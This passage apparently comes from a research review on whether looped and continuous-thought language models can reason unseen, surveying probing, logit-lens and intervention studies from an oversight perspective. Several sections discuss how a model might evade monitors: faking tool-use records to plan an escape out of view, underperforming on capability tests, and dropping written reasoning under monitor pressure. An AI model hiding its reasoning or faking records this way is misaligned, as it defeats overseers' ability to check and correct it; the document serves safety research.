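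Two models of equal depth can also differ in ability. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared how well looped and ordinary models predicted text. A looped model with 410 million parameters that ran its repeated block four times did about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. On this evidence, repeating layers helps much less than adding the same number of new ones. But text prediction may be the wrong test. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison between 12 layers run twice and 24 separate layers. The looped model was worse at predicting text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40) but better at mathematical word problems (a score of 34.3 against 29.3). An overseer cares more about how well a model solves problems, so it would be risky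 to discount looped depth because it helps less with text prediction.

### Being able to reason unseen, and doing it

Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but it doesn't measure how much of its reasoning a model hides. For example, developers can train a model to do in a single forward pass what previously took several written steps, which shortens the text without changing the depth.

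Redwood Research accepts the distinction but argues that a model able to reason without writing can more easily lose the habit of writing its reasoning down. If a model has to write to think through a long plan, training cannot easily remove the writing without also removing the plan. If it doesn't have to write, even mild pressure might remove the writing, such as developers repeatedly adjusting the model after a monitor flags its reasoning. This is an argument about incentives, and the measure itself provides no evidence for it.

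An alternative is to test directly what a model can do without a chain of thought. Redwood Research supports such tests but doesn't want them to replace measures of opaque serial depth. A model may perform below its ability in these tests, and fine-tuning it to correct this may teach it new skills, so testers have no standard way to measure its true ability. They also can't run the tests until the model exists.

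A low reported depth may be temporary. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recounts that when OpenAI defended the depth of GPT-6 Astra, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the statement was consistent with a "dial" that the company had set low but could easily turn up. Making an ordinary model deeper requires new training, whereas some looped models can run extra loops with little or no new training. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to track the greatest depth actually used, and says it would also be informative to know the greatest depth at which the model still works well.

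The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving raises a more basic objection. In remarks quoted in the same post, he says experts in circuit complexity agree that a bound on depth helps only if it is very low, and that a depth in the hundreds is "a fake bound". (The post assumes he means layers, not individual operations.) Theory gives this some support. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of its context length can track a changing state and work out whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of every length. Doubling the context adds only a constant number of layers, so a modest increase in depth may greatly increase what a model can work out unseen.

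How much depth a model needs to evade oversight is an open question. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that the amount is probably lower than it seemed before the Hugging Face incident. A model that finds a way to fake the records of its tool use can do the rest of its thinking where no monitor looks, so it need not plan a whole escape in its latents. The post guesses that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to devise a reliable way to fake the records, but that 10 or 20 times might be. If that is roughly right, a switch to 1,000 continuous thoughts would be alarming however depth is counted, but for a model with two or four loops we could conclude very little from depth alone.

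## Recurrent depth: running the same layers several times

Several looped models have open weights, so researchers can save the internal state after every loop and test what information it contains. The most studied is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*.

### How Huginn works

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. It computes each new token as follows:

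1. Two opening layers, the prelude P, convert the text *x* into an embedding *e*, which has one vector of 5,280 numbers for each token.
2. The model creates a state *s*₀ of the same size and fills it with random numbers.
3. A core block R of four layers reads the embedding and the current state and computes a new state. The model repeats this step *r* times.
4. Two closing layers, the coda C, convert the last state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

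$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them in the core block, and was trained on about 800 billion tokens.

The number of loops was chosen at random during training, so the model had to work at many depths. The average was about 32, with most draws below that and a few far above it. To save memory, each training update backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

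A model built with loops may not use them. When Geiping and colleagues first tried to train theirs, it learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. They had to change the normalization and lower the learning rate before extra loops made a difference.

### What the loops added

The table shows the finished model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where random guessing scores about 25%. ARC consists of school science questions, SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts, and MMLU covers exam subjects from law to physics.

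| Loops | ARC, easy set | ARC, hard set | SciQ | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

Recall stopped improving after about 16 loops, while scores on the harder tests kept improving up to 32. The useful number of loops also grew with the amount of material in the prompt. On the hard ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

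When Huginn could write out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it solved none of them with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops (42.1% under more lenient marking). In this test, the extra loops improved the written reasoning but did not replace it.

Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this single-pass model solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. Because the single-pass model ran eight layers and the looped model ran 132, the comparison shows that extra computation helps, but it doesn't show that looping is better than adding separate layers.

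### One state, overwritten

Huginn reuses the same weights in every loop and overwrites its state with a new one in the same format, so an overseer can look in the same place each time. But every token has its own state vector, so a thousand-token text has a thousand of them, each rewritten 32 times with no readable output in between.

Only the states after the last loop are a bottleneck on their own. The model reads the embedding again in the sixth loop, so an account of everything after the fifth would need both the states at that point and the embedding.

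Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RecurTrace* that overwriting also limits the model, because anything an earlier loop computed must fit into the current state or be lost. They add a module that lets each looped layer attend to its own outputs from up to three earlier loops. If developers adopt such modules, overseers will have to save those earlier outputs too, because the current state will no longer hold everything that passes from one loop to the next.

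Huginn normally starts each token from a fresh random state. Geiping and colleagues found that, without retraining, it also works when it starts from the last state of the previous token, and settles in one or two fewer loops. This reduces the compute needed to run the model, but it also allows latent computation to continue from token to token without passing through the text.

### How loops differ from ordinary layers

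An ordinary 132-layer model has 132 sets of weights, and the extra weights can store facts. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to memorise invented biographies. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not help a model remember more.

Looping did help with combining what the model knew. In another experiment, small models worked out nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. For expressions with up to 24 operations, a model that ran three layers four times got 92.2% right, while one with 12 separate layers got 34.8%. Both did the same number of layer computations. This is a concern for oversight because it shows that a looped model can learn to do long calculations without writing out the steps when its training requires it.

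Looped and ordinary models also change their states in different ways. *Loop-μP* (2026), a study of how to train looped models, measured the direction in which each step moves the state. In models with eight loops, all the loops except the last moved it in broadly similar directions. In an ordinary 48-layer model, the directions became less similar as layers got further apart. This suggests that loops often refine the same thing, so one reading tool might work for all of them.

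### What the trajectories show

Geiping and colleagues recorded Huginn's state after every loop and plotted its path along six directions out of 5,280. For many tokens the state converged, changing less and less until it stopped. For some it orbited, as with the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. For a few, such as "wrong" in a question with harmful intent, it drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers call a slider.

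A state that is a single number can show all three patterns. Suppose each loop multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6. Starting from 10, it goes to 8, 7, 6.5 and also approaches 6. If the multiplier is −1 instead, a state that starts at 0 alternates between 3 and 0. The state rises by 3 every loop if the multiplier is 1.

Once the state in the example converges to 6, it depends only on the input, so nobody can tell from it where the loop started or which values it passed through. Huginn behaves similarly, following much the same paths from different random starting states. An overseer who saves only the final state may therefore lose the intermediate steps, if there were any.

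Convergence is weak evidence of reasoning because it can come from the architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested networks with random, untrained weights. Most of the designs converged if they received the input again in every loop, but none did if they received it only once. They also found that in trained models, the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point and orbits are rare.

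The trajectories show when the model is still changing its state. For the harmful question, the state took longest to settle at the words that carried the intent, so slow convergence might help an overseer decide where to look. But slow convergence doesn't reveal what the model computed there. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic and that sliders may count loops, but they didn't test either idea by changing the state. To test the slider idea, a researcher could push the state along the slider's direction and check whether the model then behaves as if it had run more loops.

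### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

A model that reasons step by step in its loops should hold the result of each step before the result of the next. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this pattern in Huginn using problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They instructed the model to give only the answer, showed it four examples, and ran it for 16 loops. It got just 19% of 2,000 problems right.

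The researchers read the states with the logit lens and with the coda lens, a variant that first sends a state through Huginn's two closing layers. The results depended heavily on which of the four core layers the state came from. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one lens could easily have concluded that half of these states held nothing relevant.

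In their main test, Lu and colleagues used 67 problems that Huginn solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 in 2 × 3 + 1. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the state pointed to it and tracked the two digits' ranks from loop to loop. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have reached the top before the final one. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most problems the order reversed around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

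This is weak evidence either way about whether the model reasons step by step. The researchers compared the two digits only with the word "the", so the rise of the intermediate result may just mean that the model expected some digit. Another digit would have been a better comparison. The plotted ranks are averages over 67 problems, which would blur the steps if they came at different loops in different problems. The model may also complete a two-step sum within one or two loops. Lu and colleagues accept that their tools may have missed a subtler or more distributed chain of reasoning.

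In their test on GSM8K, Huginn without written reasoning solved 3.1% of the problems with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Huginn's loops could not replace its chain of thought, so it still needed written reasoning for hard problems, which is what an overseer would want.

### Ouro, a better-trained looped model

Huginn was a proof of concept, trained on little data by current standards. Zhu and colleagues trained a stronger family, Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and matched ordinary models two to three times their size on most tests. Ouro runs its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times, with no separate opening or closing layers and without feeding the embedding in again. Its training rewarded good predictions after every loop, not just the last.

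Ouro's larger reasoning model scored 19.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with one loop, 68.6% with two and 76.4% with four. With eight loops, more than it had trained on, its score fell to 39.3%. Blayney and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that the states kept drifting in Ouro but settled in Huginn and two other looped models. To test whether this matters, they trained small models that differed mainly in how strongly each loop carried over the old state. The ones that settled still predicted text well at 128 loops, while the one that drifted got worse when run for more loops than it had trained on. Running extra loops is therefore more practical in some looped models than in others.

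Ouro can predict a token after each of its four loops, so an overseer can read a provisional answer each time. Zhu and colleagues argue that these answers are a faithful record of the model's reasoning because they change from loop to loop. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model 1,000 pairs of questions and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. Its answers after the second loop matched those after the fourth for only 36.1% of the pairs, and probes on the state at the end of one loop did not reliably predict the next loop's answer.

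This shows that the later loops matter, but it isn't good evidence of deliberation. Two sets of random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so 36.1% agreement suggests that the model's general leaning shifted. For example, if it said "yes" to 80% of pairs after the second loop and 25% after the fourth, and the two sets of answers were independent, they would agree 35% of the time. The figure also fits badly with the paper's proposal to screen early-loop outputs for safety because they reliably predict the final ones. They may do so for routine text, but they evidently didn't for these ambiguous questions.

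One way of reducing Ouro's memory use could matter more to overseers than the number of loops. Transformers store the keys and values of earlier tokens, and Ouro normally keeps a separate store for each loop. Zhu and colleagues found that, while generating text, Ouro could keep only the fourth and last loop's store and still score 78.85% on GSM8K, compared with 78.92% when it kept them all. With only that store, the first loop on each new token reads what the fourth loop computed for earlier tokens. Information can then return from the end of the computation to the beginning without passing through a written token, so the unread chain of computation can grow with the length of the text. Ouro was not trained with this path and may not use it, but a model trained with it might.

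### Whether each loop is a stage

Ordinary models tend to go through three stages from bottom to top: they mix information between tokens, form a summary of the meaning, and refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that the looped models generally repeated these stages within every loop. This is less convenient for oversight than if each loop had its own job, such as reading the question in the first, planning in the second and checking in the third.

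In Ouro, the logit lens reads the state well by the end of a loop. The early layers of the next loop move the state away from that readable form, and the later layers bring it back. An overseer who used the lens halfway through the third loop would therefore get a worse reading than at the end of the second, even though the model had computed more. The researchers knew of no ordinary model with Huginn's pattern of mixing, which they attribute to its repeated normalization of the state.

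The repeating cycle also helps explain why Lu and colleagues' lenses gave different results. Each layer in the core block settles on its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle within each loop even after it has stopped changing from one loop to the next. This can cause tools that assume smooth change across loops to fail. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that Ouro's states can be decoded directly, but that a lens fitted by treating its loops as one long stack fails at the boundaries between loops.

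### Whether a probe works on every loop

If the state keeps the same format, a probe trained on one loop should work on the others. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* on a version of the larger Ouro model. The probes used the model's states for several finished answers to a question to pick the best answer. At the eighth of the 48 layers, a probe picked correctly 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance.

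Probes trained on the second or third loop worked on the fourth with no measurable loss. Probes trained on the first loop did 11 to 21 percentage points worse on the fourth than probes trained on the fourth itself. At layers 16 and 24, however, a probe trained on the fourth loop worked about as well on the first as one trained there, which suggests that the first loop does not store the information in a different form. The most likely explanation is that the signal is the same but weaker in the first loop, so a probe trained there learns its direction poorly. A developer who wants one probe for all loops should therefore train it on a late loop.

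In Kirin's experiments, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33–42%, which is above chance, and Kirin could not explain why. The first-loop signal at layer 8 is therefore very weak. Similar probes also worked on an ordinary model, so looping is not needed to make the information readable. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose only from 33% to 44% over the first eight loops, and a probe trained on the first loop was about 9 percentage points less accurate when applied to the eighth.

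More loops do not always make a state easier to read. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, trained probes on Ouro to judge whether an answer was safe or a maths solution correct. The probes' accuracy declined slowly from one loop to eight, while the model's own written verdicts improved. The two studies may be compatible, because Kirin's clearest gains were in the first half of the stack, whereas Chen and colleagues read a layer 80% of the way up, where most of the processing is already done on the first loop.

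Chen and colleagues also added a vector for a concept to Ouro's state and asked the model what it noticed. Ouro became better at naming the concept only when they added the vector in the last loop. Later loops may have overwritten vectors added earlier, or the model may have used them without being able to report them. Either way, asking a looped model about its earlier states seems a poor substitute for reading them.

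### Whether the early negative result holds

The evidence from better-trained language models is still mostly negative. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites a report that Ouro's reasoning version, like Huginn, gains nothing from extra loops when it must answer without written reasoning. Ouro's high scores on competition problems come from loops and written reasoning together, so they don't show that loops can replace written reasoning.

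Small models trained for the purpose give a different result. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models a shuffled list of arrows linking 16 points in a ring and asked where a walk of a given number of steps would end. The correct point after each step is known, so the researchers knew what to look for. They compared a four-layer block run eight times with an ordinary model of 32 separate layers.

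On eight-step walks, probes found the successive points in order, at roughly one step per loop. The ordinary model could also learn the task, at a lower learning rate. On four-step walks, probes found no point beyond the start in its first 25 layers, then found all of them between layers 26 and 30. Neither model wrote out its steps, and on this task the looped model's computation was much easier to follow.

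The researchers then tested whether the looped model used these states. Suppose one walk starts at point 3 and should end at 9, and another starts at 0 and should end at 7. When they copied the second walk's state into the first partway through, the model answered 7. This worked every time in two of three training runs if they copied the state after the second loop or later, while the third run needed six loops. The copied state may hold more than the current position, because when it came from a prompt with different arrows, the model gave the expected combined answer in only one of five runs.

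An overseer can't tell how many reasoning steps a model took by counting its loops. One model with only four loops performed several steps in each, so the loop count would have been an underestimate.

These results suggest that Lu and colleagues could have missed a chain of steps in Huginn. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens followed every step in only one training run for each number of loops, while probes usually succeeded. Huginn's training may also have discouraged a regular chain, because the number of loops kept changing and updates covered only the last eight loops. But Sesodia and colleagues' models had at most 26 million parameters and were trained on walks of every length, which has no equivalent in ordinary text training. Probes are also hard to apply to a large model, because researchers need to know the correct intermediate steps to train them, and most tasks that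 concern an overseer have no agreed list of steps.

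## Continuous thoughts: what can be decoded and what it causes

Continuous-thought models are easier to probe than most looped models, because their developers usually start with written solutions and train a language model to replace the written steps with latents. Each training problem therefore comes with steps that the latents might encode. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT use these steps differently in training, which affects what we can conclude when a step is decoded from the latents.

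### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which skips the conversion to a token and feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input:

$$z_k=H(x,\,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1})$$

Here *x* is the question, z_k is the *k*-th continuous thought, and H is a full forward pass that returns the last hidden state. After a fixed number of thoughts, usually six, the model switches back to text and writes its answer.

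Training on questions and answers alone did not work. GPT-2 solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems that way, compared with 16.5% when it learned to answer immediately. Hao and colleagues therefore removed the written steps gradually. Take this problem: Walt walked 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and his total from Monday to Wednesday was 41 miles. How far did he walk on Wednesday? The written solution is 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. Coconut's training would treat it as follows:

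1. The model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
2. Two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the rest.
3. Four thoughts replace the first two steps.
4. Six thoughts replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer.

Training measures errors only in the remaining text, so a thought is useful if it helps the model predict that text, whether or not it resembles the step it replaced. GPT-2 trained this way solved 34.1% of the problems, compared with 42.9% when it wrote out its steps.

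### CODI and SIM-CoT

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. In CODI, a single model plays both parts. As the teacher, it reads the question and the written steps. As the student, it reads the question and produces six continuous thoughts. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's in all M layers:

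$$L_{\text{distil}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}-h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

Training also rewards the teacher for writing correct steps and the student for giving the correct answer. The teacher's solutions leave out the last step, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it. GPT-2 solved 43.7% of the problems with CODI, about as many as with written reasoning (44.1%). Without the distillation term, GPT-2 solved only 24.5%.

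Neither method tells the model which thought should hold which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that Coconut could collapse when they increased the number of thoughts. With five thoughts, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and the logit lens decoded them mostly as numbers, with the plus and minus signs gone. Their remedy adds a decoder, a second network that receives one thought and has to write out the matching step s_k:

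$$L_{\text{step}}=-\sum_{k}\log p(s_k\mid z_k)$$

Training also uses the decoder's errors to adjust the main model, which pushes each thought to hold its own step. This raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, but CODI's only from 42.0% to 42.6%. Developers drop the decoder after training, though an overseer could keep it to translate the thoughts.

Such a translation would be weak evidence of how the model reaches its answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that when a separate decoder reads the steps, the training signal no longer passes directly through the output layer that writes the answer. A thought could encode "4 × 6 = 24" because the decoder needs it, while the model computes the answer from something else.

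### What a person can read in one problem

Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to CODI's latents as the model solved the problem about Walt. The table shows the strongest tokens next to the written solution.

| Position | Written version | Latent version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker that opens latent reasoning | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24, 16, 26 |
| Thought 1 | | punctuation |
| Thought 2 | 4 + 24 = 28 | 28, "self", 32 |
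| Thought 3 | | punctuation |
| Thought 4 | | 28, "self", 32 |
| Thought 5 | | punctuation |
| Thought 6 | | 28, "self", 32 |
| Answer | 41 − 28 = 13 | 13 |

The latent version shows both intermediate results but none of the operations. Someone who has the question can guess that 24 comes from 4 × 6, but guessing gets harder in longer problems, where several calculations could give the same number. The subtraction doesn't appear, perhaps because the teacher's solutions left out the last step. Shen and colleagues suggest that the thoughts that decode as punctuation are either placeholders or stages of an unfinished calculation, but we can't determine which by using the lens.

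Among the problems that CODI solved, the expected intermediate results were in the top five tokens 97.1% of the time when there was one step and 75.0% of the time when there were three.

### What each claim about a latent requires

When the lens reads 24 from a latent, people may draw conclusions of very different strength. Each one needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
| --- | --- |
| The latent can be decoded into a plausible step. | Compare the readings with the known steps, with steps from unrelated problems, and with readings from models that don't reason in latents. |
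| The model uses the latent. | Remove the latent, or replace it with one from another problem, and check whether the answer changes. |
| The decoded step describes how the model uses the latent. | Change the latent so that it reads 30 instead of 24, leave the question alone, and check whether the answer becomes 7. |

The answer should be 7 because 41 − (4 + 30) = 7. Removing the latent can't replace this experiment. If the model fails without the latent, the latent mattered, but perhaps for something other than the number 24.

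### Whether the answer depends on the latents

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by training Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and checked whether the answer was the same as with all six.

They used this test to find that the models almost never need latent reasoning for logic puzzles. One of the two sets of puzzles, ProsQA, lists facts about made-up categories, such as "Every rempus is a rorpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it before their answers to the puzzles settled. On GSM8K, the latent models needed between 23% and 69% of their thoughts.

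In another test, the researchers replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes whatever is specific to the problem. Accuracy on the puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8K it fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points, which is good evidence that the models use their latents for arithmetic.

But a model can depend on its latents without gaining much from them. With average thoughts, the Coconut version of GPT-2 solved only about 7% of the GSM8K problems, while a GPT-2 that had learned to answer immediately solved 16.8%. The Coconut model had probably never learned to manage without its thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also trained models that could each answer immediately, after latent reasoning or after written reasoning. One of these, GPT-2 with Coconut, solved 22.4% of the problems immediately, 22.1% after latent reasoning and 41.3% after written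 reasoning. Latent reasoning helped most in GPT-2 with CODI, where it added 5.9 percentage points over answering immediately. Most of the improvement that earlier work credited to latent reasoning seems to come from training on written solutions.

### The claim that latents search several paths at once

Hao and colleagues also drew a more ambitious conclusion, that a thought can hold several possible paths at once, so the model can explore them all before it commits to one. Their main evidence came from ProsQA, where Coconut got 97.0% of the puzzles right, against 77.5% for written reasoning. To see why Coconut did better, they made the model switch to words after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33, after the first thought. After the second, "rorpus" had 0.87, although it was on a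 different branch of the puzzle from "lempus".

In the original Coconut experiments, a version that replaced the continuous thoughts with fixed filler tokens scored 96.6% on ProsQA, and a version that went through the same training stages without any thoughts scored 95.5%. Coconut models also give the same answers when researchers remove the thoughts. These results make it unlikely that Coconut needs a latent search to solve ProsQA. Its advantage over written reasoning probably comes from the staged training.

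A model could still learn such a search under other conditions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that models trained from scratch to reason in latents search in parallel on ProsQA, while models that start from ordinary language training do not.

### Right answers and wrong answers

For arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions, not just single results. They took the ten strongest tokens at each position and worked backwards from the answer. To find the solution about Walt, for example, they would look for 28 before 13, and 24 before 28. They counted numbers from the question as available.

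This search succeeded for 65–93% of right answers but only 24–36% of wrong ones. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2–8% of the time, even with five tried per problem, so the method is not so loose that it finds a solution everywhere. Some of the gap between right and wrong answers may come from difficulty, since longer problems are probably harder both to solve and to decode. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the search found a full solution in 99% of the two-step problems the model got right, but in only 38% of the five-step problems it got right.

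The results also depend on letting the reader take numbers from the question. Without them, the share for right answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because those latents held the results of calculations but not their inputs. However, the search misses some valid solutions. In one problem, the model seems to have added three numbers in one step where the reference solution took two steps, so the search counted it as a failure.

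Latents can also suggest why a model got a problem wrong. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must work out how much she had at the start. The correct answer is $60, but the model answered 140. Its latents showed 40 and then 140, so it had apparently added the allowance to the total instead of subtracting it. The correct 60 also appeared, lower in the list.

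Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover solutions without knowing the correct one. They took the strongest number at each position, listed calculations that could have produced it, and tested them by changing the question. For instance, if a latent holds 4 × 6, changing the 6 to a 5 should change the reading from 24 to 20. When GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, they recovered a full solution in 93% of cases if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% if it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower, so failure to recover a solution could suggest that the answer is unreliable.

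This is better evidence than a single reading, because it shows that the number in the latent changes with the question as the proposed calculation predicts. But changing the question also changes the model's other activations, so this doesn't show that the answer depends on that latent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence is correlational. They cite a more direct test by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who changed latents in a CODI model and confirmed that it depended on the intermediate results.

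### What similar models without latent reasoning show

If a pattern in the latents comes from latent reasoning, it should be missing from otherwise similar models that don't reason that way. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with several such models. One went through Coconut's training stages with fixed filler tokens in place of continuous thoughts, so nothing fed back from one thought to the next. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the stages. They also tested GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning and GPT-2 with no extra training.

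On ProsQA, the model with filler tokens showed the same apparent search as Coconut. Mixing up the training stages reversed the pattern in GPT-2, even though the model still fed its thoughts back. The pattern therefore depends on the training stages and not on the feedback.

On arithmetic, the filler-token model's positions decoded into correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. In GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning, the decoded positions also alternated between results and punctuation, as CODI's did, but to a different degree. Decoding GPT-2 with no extra training yielded almost nothing useful, but the model still directed a large share of its attention to the positions reserved for thoughts. Heavy attention to a latent is therefore poor evidence that the latent matters.

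Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | GPT-2: with thoughts → without | Llama 3.2 1B: with thoughts → without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| Filler tokens, no feedback | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |

Llama's score fell 23 points when its filler tokens were removed, more than it fell when the thoughts were removed under either Coconut or CODI. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a model was reasoning from one thought to the next. GPT-2 trained with mixed stages did better without its thoughts, scoring 39.1%. Its training may have preserved its ability to write out steps, since that score is close to the 41.9% GPT-2 reached with written reasoning.

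The researchers argue that influence is a matter of degree and that it makes little sense to call a latent simply "used" or "bypassed". In each thought, they found the few directions to which the answer was most sensitive. On arithmetic, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions changed nothing, but in several of the models, strongly amplifying them changed answers more often than amplifying random ones. The amplification went up to a hundredfold, far outside what a model normally produces, so this result shows that the latents can affect ProsQA answers, but not that they normally do.

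### Larger models and steering

Chang, Bai and colleagues are much more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and argue that the latents are faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

One test of content used a linear map from the latents to the hidden states that a model has when it writes the same steps. Mapping the latents raised their similarity to those states by 0.61, on a scale whose maximum is 1. This is a weak comparison because hidden states often have a lot in common whatever the text is about. A map that ignored the latent and always returned the average state might also do much better than no map. With the logit lens, the top token was right 38% of the time.

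They also intervened on the latents, with these results:

| Change to the latents | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early one towards a state that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early one in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Replace them all with those from another problem | 2.5% |

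Nudging one latent changed more than twice as many answers as removing all of them. The nudge must therefore have added information about the answer that the latents did not already contain. This shows that people can steer the model through its latents, but it gives little evidence of what the latents held before the nudge.

Chang and colleagues interpret the result in the last row as the transfer of a "reasoning plan", because the replacement moved the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time. If this counts how often the other answer became more likely instead of less likely, chance would give about 50%. Replacing a written chain of thought changed 95% of answers, so these models followed text far more closely than latents.

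The improvement in accuracy is more convincing. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points in all 24 combinations of model, method and test when the researchers used their linear map to adjust the latents. Any one gain this small could be luck, but probably not all 24. The map therefore captures something the models use, though the gains don't show that the decoded steps describe how the models use it.

### Which disagreements are real

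Some of the conflict comes from the word "interpretable". All three 2026 studies found that latents in arithmetic problems contain information about the intermediate steps. Aswal and colleagues deny only that this information shows how the model reasons, or that it is there because thoughts were fed back into the model. Chang and colleagues had no comparison model without feedback, so their results don't contradict Aswal and colleagues.

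The studies disagree about how much the latents matter. When Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's thoughts from GPT-2, accuracy fell by 28 points, so at least 28% of its answers changed. In Chang and colleagues' larger models, 10.7% of answers changed. The most likely explanation is that larger models can do more of a school maths problem in a single forward pass. If so, tests on very small models overstate how much larger models rely on latents for the same problems.

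Researchers also disagree about how useful a decoded solution is. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current models mostly follow understandable steps and that a decoded solution, like written reasoning, can be a useful signal even without proof that the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues worry that a decoded solution can look like an explanation when the model reaches its answer another way, so a monitor may watch the wrong thing. Which view is right depends on the purpose. A signal that often accompanies wrong answers is useful for deciding which answers to check, even if its cause is unknown. But a developer who wants to rule out a hidden plan needs to know that nothing important happens outside the decoded steps, and none of these experiments shows that.

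### How far these models are from the frontier

The largest model in these studies has 8 billion parameters, and most of the detailed work used GPT-2, which has 124 million. The models produce about six thoughts and solve school maths problems that rarely need more than a few steps. They are weak even on these problems. The best of Chang and colleagues' CODI models solved 62.1% of GSM8K, against about 79% for the much smaller Ouro when it could write out its reasoning.

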